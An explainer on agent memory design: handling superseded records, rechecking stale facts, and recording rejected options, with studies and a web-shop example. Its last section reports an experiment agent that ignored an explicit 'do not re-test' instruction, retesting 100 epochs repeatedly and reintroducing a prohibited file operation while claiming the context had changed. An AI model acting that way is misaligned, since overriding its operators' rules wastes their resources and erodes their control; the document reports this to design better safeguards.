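A system can filter withdrawn records out of ordinary searches, penalize them by lowering their scores, as PACMI does, or label them with their status and a link to the replacement when it returns them. As an invented example, suppose the request about the staff page has a similarity of 0.85 to D1 and 0.60 to D2, and the penalty is 0.20.

| Design | D1 | D2 | What the model sees first |
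|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.85 | 0.60 | D1, as if it were in force |
| Penalty | 0.65 | 0.60 | D1, as if it were in force |
| Filter | Left out | 0.60 | D2 |
| Label | 0.85 | 0.60 | D1, marked "superseded on 10 June by D2", with the text of D2 |

A penalty of 0.30 would put D2 first here. But the gap between the two scores depends on how the developer worded the request, so 0.30 could be too small for another request. A penalty large enough for every request would push all withdrawn records to the bottom, which amounts to filtering them out. If the harness passes on the top five results, a penalty may only change their order and leave D1 in the context.

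*FadeMem* (2026) describes a penalty that depends on time. When a model judges that a new memory contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old memory's strength by

$$\exp\left(-\rho \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{new}} - \tau_{\text{old}}}{W},\ 0,\ 1\right)\right)$$

Here $\rho$ sets the strength of the suppression, the two $\tau$ values are the dates of the memories, $W$ is a number of days, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With $\rho = 1$ and $W = 30$, for example, D1 keeps 37% of its strength because it is 99 days older than D2. A decision that the team reversed after one day would keep 97%, although it is no more in force than D1. The formula therefore doesn't suit decisions that somebody has replaced, though it may suit interests that fade.

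A filter avoids these problems if it runs before the harness cuts the list to the top few results. If the harness first cuts the list to three and all three are withdrawn, filtering leaves nothing, even if D2 was fourth.

*LatticeMind* (2026), a design for several agents that share a memory, compares each new claim about the state of the software with the current value, using evidence and recency, and uses a model only to break ties. It labels the winner as current and keeps the loser, labelled as superseded or contested. The agents then read a document that lists the current state, the contested items and the past changes separately, so old records are available without competing with current ones for a place in the ranking. In the web shop, Postgres would appear under the current state, and the move from Redis on 10 June under past changes.

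### Questions about the past

In August a developer asks, "Why does the old login code use Redis?" A filtered search returns D2 and perhaps C1, so the agent either says it has no record of Redis or guesses a reason, such as speed. The reason recorded in F1 is that the hosting plan included Redis, but F1 is withdrawn too. A history search must therefore be able to follow links from one withdrawn record to another.

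The simplest arrangement gives the agent one search tool with two modes:

```python
def search(query, mode="present", as_of=None, limit=5):
    if mode == "present":
        pool = [r for r in records if r.status == "active"]
        return most_similar(query, pool)[:limit]

    pool = [r for r in records if as_of is None or in_force(r, as_of)]
    hits = most_similar(query, pool)[:limit]
    return [add_status_and_replacement(r) for r in hits]
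```

(A full version would also send records that need verification for a check.)

The model then has to choose the mode by judging what the question means, and it will sometimes be wrong. Dates and phrases like "used to" are useful clues, but verb tense is a poor guide. A developer who asks "Why does the old login code use Redis?" is asking about the past, despite the present tense. One who asks "What did we decide about login sessions?" most likely wants the decision that holds now.

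If the agent treats a question about the past as one about the present, the developer gets an incomplete answer and can ask again. The opposite mistake is more serious because it puts D1 in the context just before the agent writes code. The agent should therefore assume by default that a request is about the present. For a question such as "Why did we leave Redis, and could we go back?", it should run both searches and keep the results apart.

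The purpose can also change within a conversation. After the agent explains the old code, the developer may say, "Fine, now add logins for suppliers." D1 is still in the context from the previous answer, so the harness should run a new search for current records before the agent changes anything.

### Requests that assume an old fact

A filter does little for the request "Lengthen the timeout in the Redis configuration", because the request itself assumes Redis is still in use. In the *STALE* tests, even the best plain model usually accepted a question's outdated assumption. Leaving out D1 may make the mistake harder to catch, because if no retrieved record mentions Redis, the model has less reason to suspect that the developer is wrong.

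The harness should therefore also check the request against withdrawn records, but only to find outdated assumptions. If it finds one, it adds a correction, such as "Login sessions moved from Redis to Postgres on 10 June (D2)". PACMI's premise check does this for superseded facts.

The developer wants customers to stay logged in for longer, so the agent should find out where the timeout is set now, change it there, and mention that the Redis configuration no longer has any effect. If it can't find the current setting, it should ask.

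A request that looks like a mistake may be a new decision. "Put the staff login sessions in Redis" may come from a developer who has forgotten what happened in June, or from one who has just bought a separate Redis service. The agent should point out D2, ask whether the developer still wants to use Redis, and record a new decision if the developer confirms.

### When the model has the right record and follows the old one

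A *retrieval failure* occurs when D2 never reaches the context. A *use failure* occurs when D2 is in the context but the agent still follows D1. Better search helps only with retrieval failures, but a test that scores only final answers can't distinguish the two.

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolates use failures with questions from MemoryAgentBench. The model reads numbered statements, and if two conflict, the higher-numbered one replaces the other. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so Kyd counts as the right answer.

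In the first experiment, the researchers used word matching to search a history of 455 statements and gave the results to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They varied how much text the search returned.

| Retrieved text | All 100 questions | 74 with an obsolete statement | 26 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 45% | 25.7% | 100% |
| 128 tokens | 40% | 20.3% | 96.2% |
| 256 tokens | 36% | 16.2% | 92.3% |
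| 512 tokens | 32% | 12.2% | 88.5% |

The newest statement was retrieved every time, so better retrieval could not have prevented these errors. The obsolete statement was also retrieved at every size, so the drop from 25.7% to 12.2% came from adding other text around a conflict that the model already handled badly.

The second experiment kept the amount of text constant. For each of the 74 questions, the model saw four statements, which were the current one and either three unrelated ones or the obsolete one and two unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the obsolete one reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the obsolete answer, although they had been told in the prompt that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones.

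The obsolete answers were mostly true in the real world, though. In one case, the obsolete answer for the capital of France was Paris and the current one was Harare. The models may therefore have answered from their training, and the age of a statement may have had little effect. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with unfamiliar names. The same bias could affect project records. Redis is a common place to keep login sessions, so training may bias a model toward D1 over D2. The models were also small, and the exact scores depended on the prompt. With an earlier prompt that encouraged the model to answer "unknown", Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.7% without the obsolete statement and 12.2% with it.

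*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six complete memory systems for both kinds of failure. It used generated chat histories for 12 invented users, with an average of about 204,000 tokens and 124 questions per user. Some questions concerned facts that had changed. Others concerned stable facts that a later, false remark contradicted, or preferences that held only under certain conditions. In this table, the first number is the percentage of questions for which the right memory was among the top three results, and the second is the percentage the system answered correctly.

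| System | Changed facts | False contradictions | Conditional preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 52 / 36 | 36 / 26 | 81 / 71 |
| LangMem | 78 / 50 | 32 / 19 | 20 / 16 |
| Letta | 54 / 40 | 42 / 22 | 90 / 84 |
| MemOS | 55 / 38 | 57 / 44 | 89 / 84 |
| Mem0 | 20 / 12 | 29 / 19 | 82 / 77 |
| Memobase | 59 / 41 | 53 / 42 | 30 / 24 |

For changed facts, Mem0 mostly failed at retrieval, with the right memory missing from its top three results 80% of the time. LangMem found the right memory far more often, but its accuracy was 29 points lower than its retrieval rate. This means it retrieved the right memory but still answered wrongly on at least 29% of the questions. The true share may be higher, because a system can sometimes answer correctly without retrieving the right memory.

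The systems also gave many correct answers without tracking how the facts had changed. The best system, MemOS, correctly identified both whether a fact had changed and the order of the changes in only 38% of cases.

Returning more results can reduce retrieval failures. When Tao and colleagues increased the number of results from two to five, Letta's chance of including the right memory rose from 52% to 73%. They didn't report whether its answers improved, and the experiments with larger amounts of text give reason to doubt that they did. A longer list is more likely to contain D2, but it gives the model more to sort through. Filtering out withdrawn records first shortens the list.

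### Do models obey a status label?

Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems retire superseded facts, rank them lower or mark them as inactive, but they didn't test these remedies. The 43.1% that Shen and colleagues measured for revoked policies comes from a comparison between returning the policy and leaving it out. None of these studies presents the same superseded record to a model with and without a visible label, so they don't measure how much the label helps. Repeating the four-statement experiment with "superseded" written in front of the obsolete statement could measure this.

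The nearest evidence concerns other labels, "hypothetical" and "draft". *Memgine* (Liotta, 2026) describes a program that assembles an agent's context by fixed rules. An earlier version put these labels on what-if scenarios and drafts and told the model to respect them. On questions that test whether such material leaks into real decisions, GPT-5.2 scored 93.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.3%. Liotta attributes the lower score to Opus 4.6 treating the labels as information about the text, not as an instruction to disregard it. When the program removed the labeled facts from the context, the scores were 95.6% and 100%.

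In *Beyond Conversation* (Liotta, 2025), recording which facts had been superseded raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.3% but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.9% to 58.2%. Liotta suggests that the explicit status data confused Opus 4.5, but did not test this. GPT-5.2 also mentioned superseded facts more often with this tracking (34.4% of the time, compared with 23.0% without it). These rates are hard to interpret because the model mentioned such facts 19.7% of the time even when it had no history to draw on.

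Both of Liotta's studies are self-published and use StateBench, a benchmark from the same source. The earlier test of the markers appears only as a brief comparison between versions of the program. Still, a drop to 33.3% is large enough to show that labels that work with one model may not work with the next.

The position of a label may also matter. Memgine at first listed conclusions based on a fact that was later corrected in a separate "outdated" section, and GPT-5.2 answered 80.0% of the questions about them correctly. When Memgine instead placed each conclusion directly under the corrected fact, with a note to recalculate it, the score rose to 97.8%. In the web shop, N1 would then appear below D2 as "Timeouts are set in the Redis configuration: recheck, because this relied on D1", so the model wouldn't have to connect two distant parts of the context.

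### Finding the versions first, then choosing

In MemoryAgentBench, every system is told that newer facts have higher numbers, but most still do badly. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, report that the best published system, HippoRAG-v2, answered 54% of the single-fact questions correctly, compared with 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep. On questions that combine several facts, none of 22 systems scored above 7%.

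Reddy and Challaram divided the task into two steps. A model first lists the retrieved statements that bear on the question, in a structured form. A separate step then applies the rule and takes the statement with the highest number. For login sessions, the model would list "Redis, 3 March" and "Postgres, 10 June", and the rule would select Postgres. On the longest histories, of about 262,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini answered 82% of single-fact questions correctly with this method, and GPT-4o answered 93%. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-4o mini answered 27% correctly and GPT-4o answered 41%.

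A revised version of the paper found that the fixed rule accounted for little of the improvement, contrary to what the title suggests. With the same model and the same ten retrieved passages, the two-step method beat the ordinary one by 10.8 percentage points on average and by 21 on the longest histories. Changing only how the system made the final choice contributed 2.0 points on average and nothing on the longest histories. Apparently a model can choose the newest item from a short, clean list, but has much more trouble when it must find the versions, compare them and write the answer in one step.

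Even this comparison is confounded, because the two methods also differed in their prompts, format and temperature (a setting for how random the output is), as Poikarayil and colleagues point out. On 45 questions from LongMemEval, one method answered 26 correctly and the other 29, which was not a significant difference. The result therefore applies mainly to questions about current values where every fact carries a version number. A store with start dates and replacement links comes close to meeting that condition.

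### When old experience helps a coding agent

An old record can do harm even if nothing in it is wrong. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a pool of 300 records of past bug fixes and 99 new bugs to fix. (Their system is not the REM database mentioned earlier.) For each new bug, the benchmark identified a related past fix.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 24.9% of the bugs without memory, averaged over three runs. When given a summary or the full log of the related fix, it fixed 23 or 24 bugs, compared with 23 in the matching run without memory. REM instead condenses each past fix into a document of about 270 tokens, which covers where the bug was, what caused it, and how the agent fixed it and checked the fix. The document alone raised the average to 26.9%.

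REM also stores the actual edits and checks from the old fix. Chen and colleagues tested when to show this longer record:

| When the agent sees the longer record | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Never | 26.9% |
| At its first edit to the source code | 25.3% |
| After its first failed test, then for the rest of the run | 24.9% |
| After its first failed test, for one turn only | 27.6% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, nor is the 2.7-point gain over no memory. But REM was ahead of no memory in all three runs and used 17% fewer tokens, weighted by price.

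For stronger models, the same documents were a disadvantage:

| Model | No memory | Short document | Document and longer record for one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 24.2% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2% | 27.3% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |

These figures come from one run per model, so the small differences mean little. The drop for Opus 4.8 is eight bugs, more than the spread of three between Sonnet 4.5's runs without memory. Poor retrieval can't explain the drop either, because Opus 4.8 still reached only 42.4% when given the document for the correct related fix. Chen and colleagues think that the old solution displaces the reasoning of an agent that would have found the bug by itself. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

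The past fixes in this study were not withdrawn, and Chen and colleagues did not examine how they age. But the results weaken the argument for showing an agent its history in case it helps. It is better to show a withdrawn record when a test fails. For example, if the staff page can't connect to Redis, the harness can search the withdrawn records, find D1, and show it to the agent with a note that D2 replaced it. Once the agent has corrected its code, the harness can remove D1 from the context, although Chen and colleagues note that the agent's own response to the record remains in the history.

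### Which choices belong in code

Code should decide whether a withdrawn record reaches the model during ordinary work. When Shen and colleagues left revoked policies out of retrieval, agents never took the forbidden action, and removing drafts made a large difference for Opus 4.6. Unlike a label, a filter also behaves the same way when the team changes models.

Code should also follow the link from D1 to D2, or pick the newest of several records that the store already treats as versions of one fact. The revised results from Reddy and Challaram suggest that this adds little accuracy over a model with a clean list. However, code uses less compute and gives the same result every time.

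However, a newest-first rule can select the wrong record. *MemTxn* (2026) describes a memory system that selects the latest version in code, and states that this step applies a rule about order and doesn't establish what is true. In the false contradictions tested by Tao and colleagues, the latest statement is the wrong one. A newest-first rule will select it unless the system has already judged which source may replace which.

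Judging whether two texts conflict needs a model because it depends on what they mean. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested a detector that looks for opposing words. The detector found only 18.1% of the conflicts caused by differences in time, context or source. MemTxn's trigger treats two facts as versions of each other if their keys match exactly or share at least 60% of their words, so, like last write wins, it fails to link D1 and D2 if the agent filed them under unrelated keys. Recognising a false assumption in a request also depends on meaning, as does telling a question about the past from one about the present.

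Once the model has made a judgement, the store should keep it. Qin and Lu gave systems two conflicting reports about where an object was, followed by a check that settled the matter. With a plain store, which left the model to work out the answer for each question, systems detected the conflict 96.4% of the time but gave the right location after the check only 57.1% of the time. When the store recorded the outcome, accuracy was 97.9%.

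A filter's one serious drawback is that it also hides records that somebody withdrew by mistake. If those records were shown with a label instead, the model could at least detect that a "superseded" record fits the facts better than its replacement. The harness can recover some of this ability by reporting how many withdrawn records matched a search, without showing their text. The agent can then open the history if the current records don't make sense. This is not enough for constraints like C1, because an agent that doesn't see the rule has no reason to look for it.

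## Checking memories that may be out of date

The methods so far depend on someone learning something new, and nobody did between 1 and 10 June. F1 was false but still marked active, so a filter on status would have let it through. The agent could have found out that F1 was false only from the provider's account page, so it needs a reason to look there at the right time.

### What can trigger a recheck

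Age is the easiest trigger to build because it needs only the date of the last check, but it works badly for F1. If the agent rechecks every 60 days, it reads the account page on 2 May, finds Redis still in the plan, and doesn't look again until 1 July. A weekly check would find the change on 2 June, after twelve checks that found nothing.

An expiry date suits a record that may stop being true at a foreseeable time. For example, if the hosting contract was due for renewal on 1 June, the agent could have added that date to F1 in March. When the date arrives, the agent should normally check whether the record still holds. It should stop relying on the record without checking only if the end is certain, as with a ban on deployments until 15 June.

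The harness can also check the source for changes. It could store a hash of the account page with F1, recompute it every night, and mark F1 for verification if the hashes differ. This takes little compute and would have caught the change within a day, as long as the provider updated the page on time. However, it raises a false alarm whenever the provider redesigns the page, and it can't work for a record whose source is a developer's remark.

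The remaining trigger is an action that would have serious consequences if the record were wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The record is the same in both cases, so no score based on the record alone can distinguish them.

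*Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes EnvProbe, a system that gives each stored belief four scores from 0 to 1, based on its importance to the task, how much the planned action depends on it, the time since it was last checked, and the model's uncertainty about it. EnvProbe adds the scores and checks the highest-ranked belief if its total passes a threshold and the budget allows. Because the scores are added, an important belief that the agent has just confirmed can score 2, the same as an old, doubtful belief that nothing depends on. Multiplying the doubt (time since the last check and uncertainty) by the stakes (importance and dependence) avoids this.

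### When a check is worth its cost

The simplest rule is to check a record when

$$p \times L > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the record is invalid, *L* is the loss from acting on it if it is, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the team reckons that there is a 2% chance each month of the provider dropping Redis. On 5 June, 94 days after the agent recorded F1, *p* is about 6%. Reading the account page takes one minute. With invented losses, the rule gives:

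| Planned action | Loss if F1 is false | Expected loss on 5 June | Check? | Age at which a check starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a casual question about the plan | 5 minutes | 0.3 minutes | No | 11 months |
| Write the staff login page for Redis | 4 hours | 14.4 minutes | Yes | 6 days |
| Move all customers to a new Redis setup | 16 hours | 57.6 minutes | Yes | 1.5 days |

The last column shows that no one expiry period is correct even for a single record, because the right period depends on what the agent is about to do.

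The simple rule leaves out the loss from not acting. If the check shows that Redis is gone, the developer still has to wait while the agent works out another plan. Let θ be the loss from acting on a false record and κ the loss from declining to act. The expected loss is *p*θ for acting unchecked, κ for declining, and *c* + *p*κ for a perfectly reliable check, since the agent then declines only if the record is false. Checking is better than acting unchecked when *p*(θ − κ) > *c*, and better than declining when (1 − *p*)κ > *c*. The *L* in the simple rule is therefore θ − κ, the extra loss from acting on a false record compared with declining.

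Unreliable checks change the result more. Suppose the agent can only ask the provider's support chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and that declining loses 30 minutes. A "yes, Redis is included" lowers *p* from 6% to 1.6%, and a "no" raises it to 20%. With these numbers, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose between about 3 and 30 hours. For smaller losses, the agent should act without asking. For larger ones, even a "yes" would leave too much risk to act, so the agent should decline without asking or find a better source. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, as the stakes rise, the best choice for the same record can move from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

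The rule also needs a reasonable value for *p*, and the model's own confidence is a poor guide. In the same study, raw confidence differed from the actual error rate by about 32 percentage points on average. Fitting the estimates to past cases reduced the gap to about 8 points.

### Why one expiry period fails

If every record in the web shop expired after 30 days, C1 would expire on 2 April, and the agent could then change the production database without approval. R1 would expire on 4 April, and cookies would look like a new idea again. F1 could still be wrong for up to a month before anyone noticed. A shorter period would catch F1 sooner, but C1 and R1 would also expire sooner.

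Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, built a benchmark around differences in whether and how a memory needs checking. A restaurant's opening hours need to be checked again next month, while "I always prefer dark mode" doesn't. If a user says "make it like last time" and several earlier documents fit, no outside source can settle what the user meant, so the agent has to ask. An agent may therefore need to ask a person about an expired record instead of looking up the answer.

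The benchmark also suggests that models can recognise that a memory needs checking without choosing to check it. When asked to label each case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "verify" for 89% of the cases that needed it. When asked to pick a tool, it chose the source check for only 56% of them. The small model Qwen3.5-9B chose "verify" for 67% and the source check for 6%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 18 such cases and the two tests used different prompts.

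### What agents check when they choose for themselves

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* tested what agents choose to check when they are allowed only a few checks. In its main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a software company's marketing, each with a link to an archived source. According to one memory, discounts brought in new accounts but hurt renewals, and should not be used again. On day 68, a new analysis finds that the reported harm to renewals was an error, and discounts are approved, but nobody updates the memory.

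On day 76 the agent may open the sources of two memories. On day 79 a competitor cuts its prices again, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent has to choose a response. If it opened the source of its memory about discounts, it has seen the correction, because the archive returns the newer record along with the original.

In the first run, agents opened that source in 20.1% of episodes, less than the 33% expected from choosing two memories at random. When the same memory reported the benefits of discounts without the warning, agents opened its source in 66.9% of episodes. The study doesn't establish why, but a clear prohibition may look settled.

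The experimenter then replaced one of the agent's two checks with the source of the discount memory. This table gives the share of decisions that followed the withdrawn constraint:

| Run | Agent chose both checks | Experimenter chose one |
|---|---|---|
| First run, six models | 77.3% | 3.3% |
| Repeat with new wording | 74.7% | 2.0% |
| Purchasing scenario | 74.7% | 13.3% |
| Purchasing scenario, corrected | 76.0% | 2.7% |
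| Ten other models, marketing scenario | 63.2% | 1.2% |

The first version of the purchasing scenario contained contradictory deadlines, which gave agents a separate reason to avoid the newly approved vendor. The corrected run differed only in the sentence that caused the contradiction.

Agents rarely ignored a correction they had seen, and mostly failed because they didn't choose to open the source that settled the question. In the first two runs, when they chose their own checks, all 69 that opened that source followed the current record, compared with 3 of the 231 that didn't.

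The forced check measures how much of the harm comes from that choice. It can't serve as a scheduler, because the experimenter picked the record knowing which constraint had been withdrawn. A system that already knew this could just update the memory. When the constraint was still valid, forcing the check changed decisions by at most 2 percentage points in the original six-model runs.

Agents also opened the decisive source more often when they were allowed more checks. They opened it in 5.3% of episodes with one check, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Four checks cover most of a store with six memories, but a project store may hold thousands.

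#### A rule and a date

A further experiment added one sentence telling the agent to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of its options. The store now had three such memories, only one of them stale. With two checks, agents opened the stale memory's source in 99.7% of episodes, up from 10.0%, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. With one check, they opened it in only 43.7% of episodes, not far above the 33% expected from choosing among the three at random. A similar sentence telling the agent to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

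Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory didn't clearly help either. A date shows that a source has changed, but not whether the change matters. Three of the six sources had newer records, and two of these only confirmed the old memory. Agents opened the decisive source in 15.3% of episodes with the dates and 19.3% without them. The official verdict was "inconclusive", since the data allow for a small effect in either direction. The dates did draw agents to another source that had changed but didn't affect the decision.

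The successful rule fits its test store unusually well because the stale memory there prohibits the tempting action. In the web shop, the same rule would lead the agent to check C1 and perhaps R1, which are both still sound, but not F1, which is an ordinary fact. A better instruction for the shop would be to check the facts that the planned action relies on. All the experiments come from one author and use scripted stores, so they don't show how often constraints go stale in real projects.

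How much harm an error does matters too. These agents were too cautious and passed up a discount the company had approved. The opposite error, losing a valid constraint, can do much more damage.

#### Telling the agent what to check first

A memory store could include a field that indicates which record to check first. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026) compared ways to write this field. Claude Opus 5 chose the right record in 0 of 40 episodes when the field contained only the record's identifier, and in all 40 when it contained a description of what to look for. In a later test, adding the identifier after the description brought the result back to 0 of 40.

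GPT-5.6 models followed both the description and the identifier. Across six models, the description beat the identifier by 35 percentage points, but across a different set of nine, the gap was only 7 points and didn't meet the study's own standard. The description also didn't always improve the final decision, moving Opus 5 towards the current record but Claude Fable 5.1 away from it. If the harness can already identify which source to open, having it open the source is safer than asking the model to.

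### Links to the evidence behind a lesson

Agents also store general lessons from past tasks, and these can be wrong from the start. A log may show that a run failed but not which of its fifty steps caused the failure, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent solved a task in all three attempts without memory but failed it with memory. A model judge traced 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed.

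WikiTrace keeps three linked layers for each past run: up to three short lessons, a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and the full log. A new task starts with all the lessons in the context. The prompt instructs the agent to open the evidence behind a lesson if it lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to open evidence again whenever an action fails.

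The researchers tested this on eight sets of tasks, including household tasks in a text world and customer service:

| Memory | Average score | Tasks usually solved without memory that the agent now failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links to past runs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent again without memory, and shows how much its results vary by chance.

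In the text-world tasks, agents opened past runs in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. The links helped most when an agent opened a run because an attempt had failed or it doubted a lesson. It then scored 10.4 points higher than the agent with lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. Opening a run changed the agent's plan 43% of the time, most often by correcting a lesson.

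Some of the improvement came from something other than reading the evidence. Even when agents with links never opened one, they scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than agents given only lessons, depending on the benchmark and difficulty. The agents with links also reported using fewer lessons. The two systems had different prompts as well as different files, so the instruction to question a lesson may have helped by itself.

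A provenance link protects an agent only if something prompts the agent to follow it. Every memory in the stale-constraints study had a working link, but agents left the decisive one unopened in about four out of five episodes. WikiTrace's prompt lists when to open a link. One of those occasions, a failed action, is especially useful because it is hard to overlook. However, the July timeout change in the web shop produces no failure, so the agent would need a different trigger to open the link.

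The link must also lead to a source that can show the change. Lee and colleagues tested lessons that were wrong or misapplied, not ones that had gone stale. An old log is good evidence about an old run, but it can't show what changed afterwards. If F1 links to a saved copy of the March price list, opening it on 5 June will only confirm that the plan includes Redis. The agent needs the live account page, or an archive that attaches later corrections, as the one in the stale-constraints study did.

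### What constant checking costs

An agent that rechecks every record before using it gets little benefit from its memory. The records still show where to look, but checking them takes most of the time they should have saved. In Song and Cai's tests, each check uses one of a fixed number of steps, leaving fewer for the task.

Wang and colleagues measured the overhead of checking memories on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, using 100 tasks, each tested with both accurate and stale memory. Their system, AMV-Guard, checks a record only if the result could change the agent's decision and the expected benefit justifies the overhead.

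| Policy | Tasks completed | Episodes with a harmful action | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 35.5% | 19.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 11.0% | 8.5% | 5.60 |
| AMV-Guard | 28.0% | 10.0% | 2.09 |

Checking everything cut completed tasks by more than two-thirds and let the agent carry out only 55% of safe actions. AMV-Guard avoided nearly as much harm with less than half the checking effort, though it completed fewer tasks than an agent that never checked.

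On ToolSandbox, another simulated environment, checking everything instead raised task success from 68.2% to 74.6%. AMV-Guard reached 73.9% with 38% lower checking costs. It approved no harmful actions, but it carried out an approved action in only 44% of cases. These harm figures cover only the consequences that the simulators score.

For the web shop, the harness could apply the simple rule before each piece of work:

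```python
def before_work(plan):
    for r in records_behind(plan):      # follows based_on links
        months = months_since(r.last_checked)
        p = 1 - (1 - r.monthly_change) ** months
        if p * loss_if_wrong(plan, r) > r.check_cost:
            check_live_source(r)
```

AMV-Guard runs its checks just before an action that changes something outside the agent. For coding, that can be too late, because the agent has already spent the four hours by then. If the agent plans the staff login page on 5 June, the harness can check then. The plan relies on D1, which links to F1, so the harness opens the account page, finds that Redis is gone, and marks D1 for verification five days earlier than in the original story.

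The numbers don't have to be accurate for this to work. If the true chance of losing Redis were 0.2% a month instead of 2%, the expected loss would still be about 1.4 minutes, which is more than the one minute the check takes. Missing links do more harm than inaccurate numbers, as they did in the tests of Tether. AMV-Guard uses a model and fixed rules to find the records that an action relies on. It found 92% to 96% of the critical records when tested on unfamiliar tools and wording.

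## Remembering rejected options and failed attempts

An agent that finds D1 can follow its link to D2, but R1, the proposal to keep login sessions in cookies, has no replacement to link to. A search limited to active records also leaves R1 out. That does no harm while the agent writes code for Postgres, but when it has to choose a new place for login sessions on 10 June, it may well propose cookies again.

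### A full record for R1

Until now R1 has consisted of an option and a reason. A fuller record, with invented measurements, would be:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| question | Where to keep login sessions |
| option | In browser cookies |
| status | Withdrawn on 5 March: rejected |
| reason | Login sessions exceed the 4 KB cookie limit |
| evidence | Sizes of 200 login sessions on 5 March, from 5 KB to 11 KB |
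| scope | Whole login sessions in this shop, but not small cookies such as a language setting |
| rejected by | The agent, within its remit |
| reopen if | The largest login session is below 4 KB |
| instead | The current decision on the same question |

The *question* field solves the retrieval problem. D1, D2 and R1 are all filed under the same question, so the harness can fetch every rejected option for that question before the agent records a new decision.

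The *instead* field should be a link, because the alternative can go out of date too. If the agent had written "use Redis" there in March, reading R1 in June would lead it back to Redis.

A program can test the *reopen if* condition by measuring the login sessions again. The condition matters only when someone is making a choice, so nobody has to monitor it. If it holds, cookies become a proposal again and still need a decision, because the size limit settled the matter in March and nobody examined other objections, such as the difficulty of cancelling a login session stored in the customer's browser.

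### Four reasons for not doing something

"We decided against it" can describe four situations, and each should prevent something different:

| Situation | What the record should prevent | What reopens the option |
|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed | Repeating the attempt under the same conditions | A change that affects the cause of the failure |
| Judged worse than another option | Repeating the comparison with the same information | A change in either option, or the loss of the winner |
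| Forbidden | Doing it at all, even if it would work | Permission from somebody entitled to give it |
| Not tried for lack of time | Nothing | Time to try it |

R1 is closest to "tried and failed", though it rests on a measurement rather than a trial. Suppose the agent had also considered Postgres in March and rejected it as slower than Redis. That rejection depends on Redis being available, so it should have a dependency edge to D1, and the agent should revisit the comparison when D1 loses its basis. R1 needs no such edge because its reason doesn't mention Redis.

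A prohibition should be an active constraint like C1. If the store files it as a rejected option, the filter may hide it, or the agent may decide the reason no longer applies and take the prohibited action. An untried option belongs among the open proposals. If the agent records it as rejected, a later agent may assume someone found a problem with it.

### When the agent says the context is different

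*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated experiments on Amazon's book recommendations. The experiments used AutoResearch, a method in which a language model repeatedly edits a training script or its settings, runs the training and keeps changes that improve a score. Two separate systems ran more than 220 experiments.

In one system, the agent tried training a model for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The model overfitted, learning its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The instructions then included the line "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test", but the agent tested 100 epochs at least six times across several runs. It justified repeated tests of failed settings by saying the context was now different.

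In the other system, an agent reintroduced the same prohibited file operation six times within four iterations. The system also lost about five iterations, at 9 to 19 hours each, to configurations already recorded as failures. Chandran and colleagues blame limited context, no lasting memory of negative results, and the agent's tendency to rationalise. A lack of memory can't fully explain the 100-epoch tests, since the prohibition was in the instructions. The researchers say written instructions reduce such repeats without eliminating them, but give no figures for runs without them.

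The agent's excuse is sometimes sound. Overfitting depends partly on the amount of data, and the team increased the data to 10 million books and later changed the model's inputs. The researchers themselves retested earlier design choices on the larger dataset before keeping them. One new test of 100 epochs could have been reasonable at that point, but not a third or fourth on the same data.

The instruction gave no way to distinguish these cases. A better instruction would be "100 epochs overfits on the current dataset. Test it once more if the dataset has at least doubled since the last test." The harness can then compare the current dataset size with the size at the last test and block the run if it hasn't at least doubled. After a permitted retest, the harness records the new size so that the same growth can't allow another retest.

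A reopening condition can't cover every relevant change, so the agent should be able to request an exception by naming what has changed and explaining how that affects the recorded reason. "The context is different" does neither. For R1, "we removed the shopping basket from the login session" would be a good argument, while "we no longer have Redis" would not.

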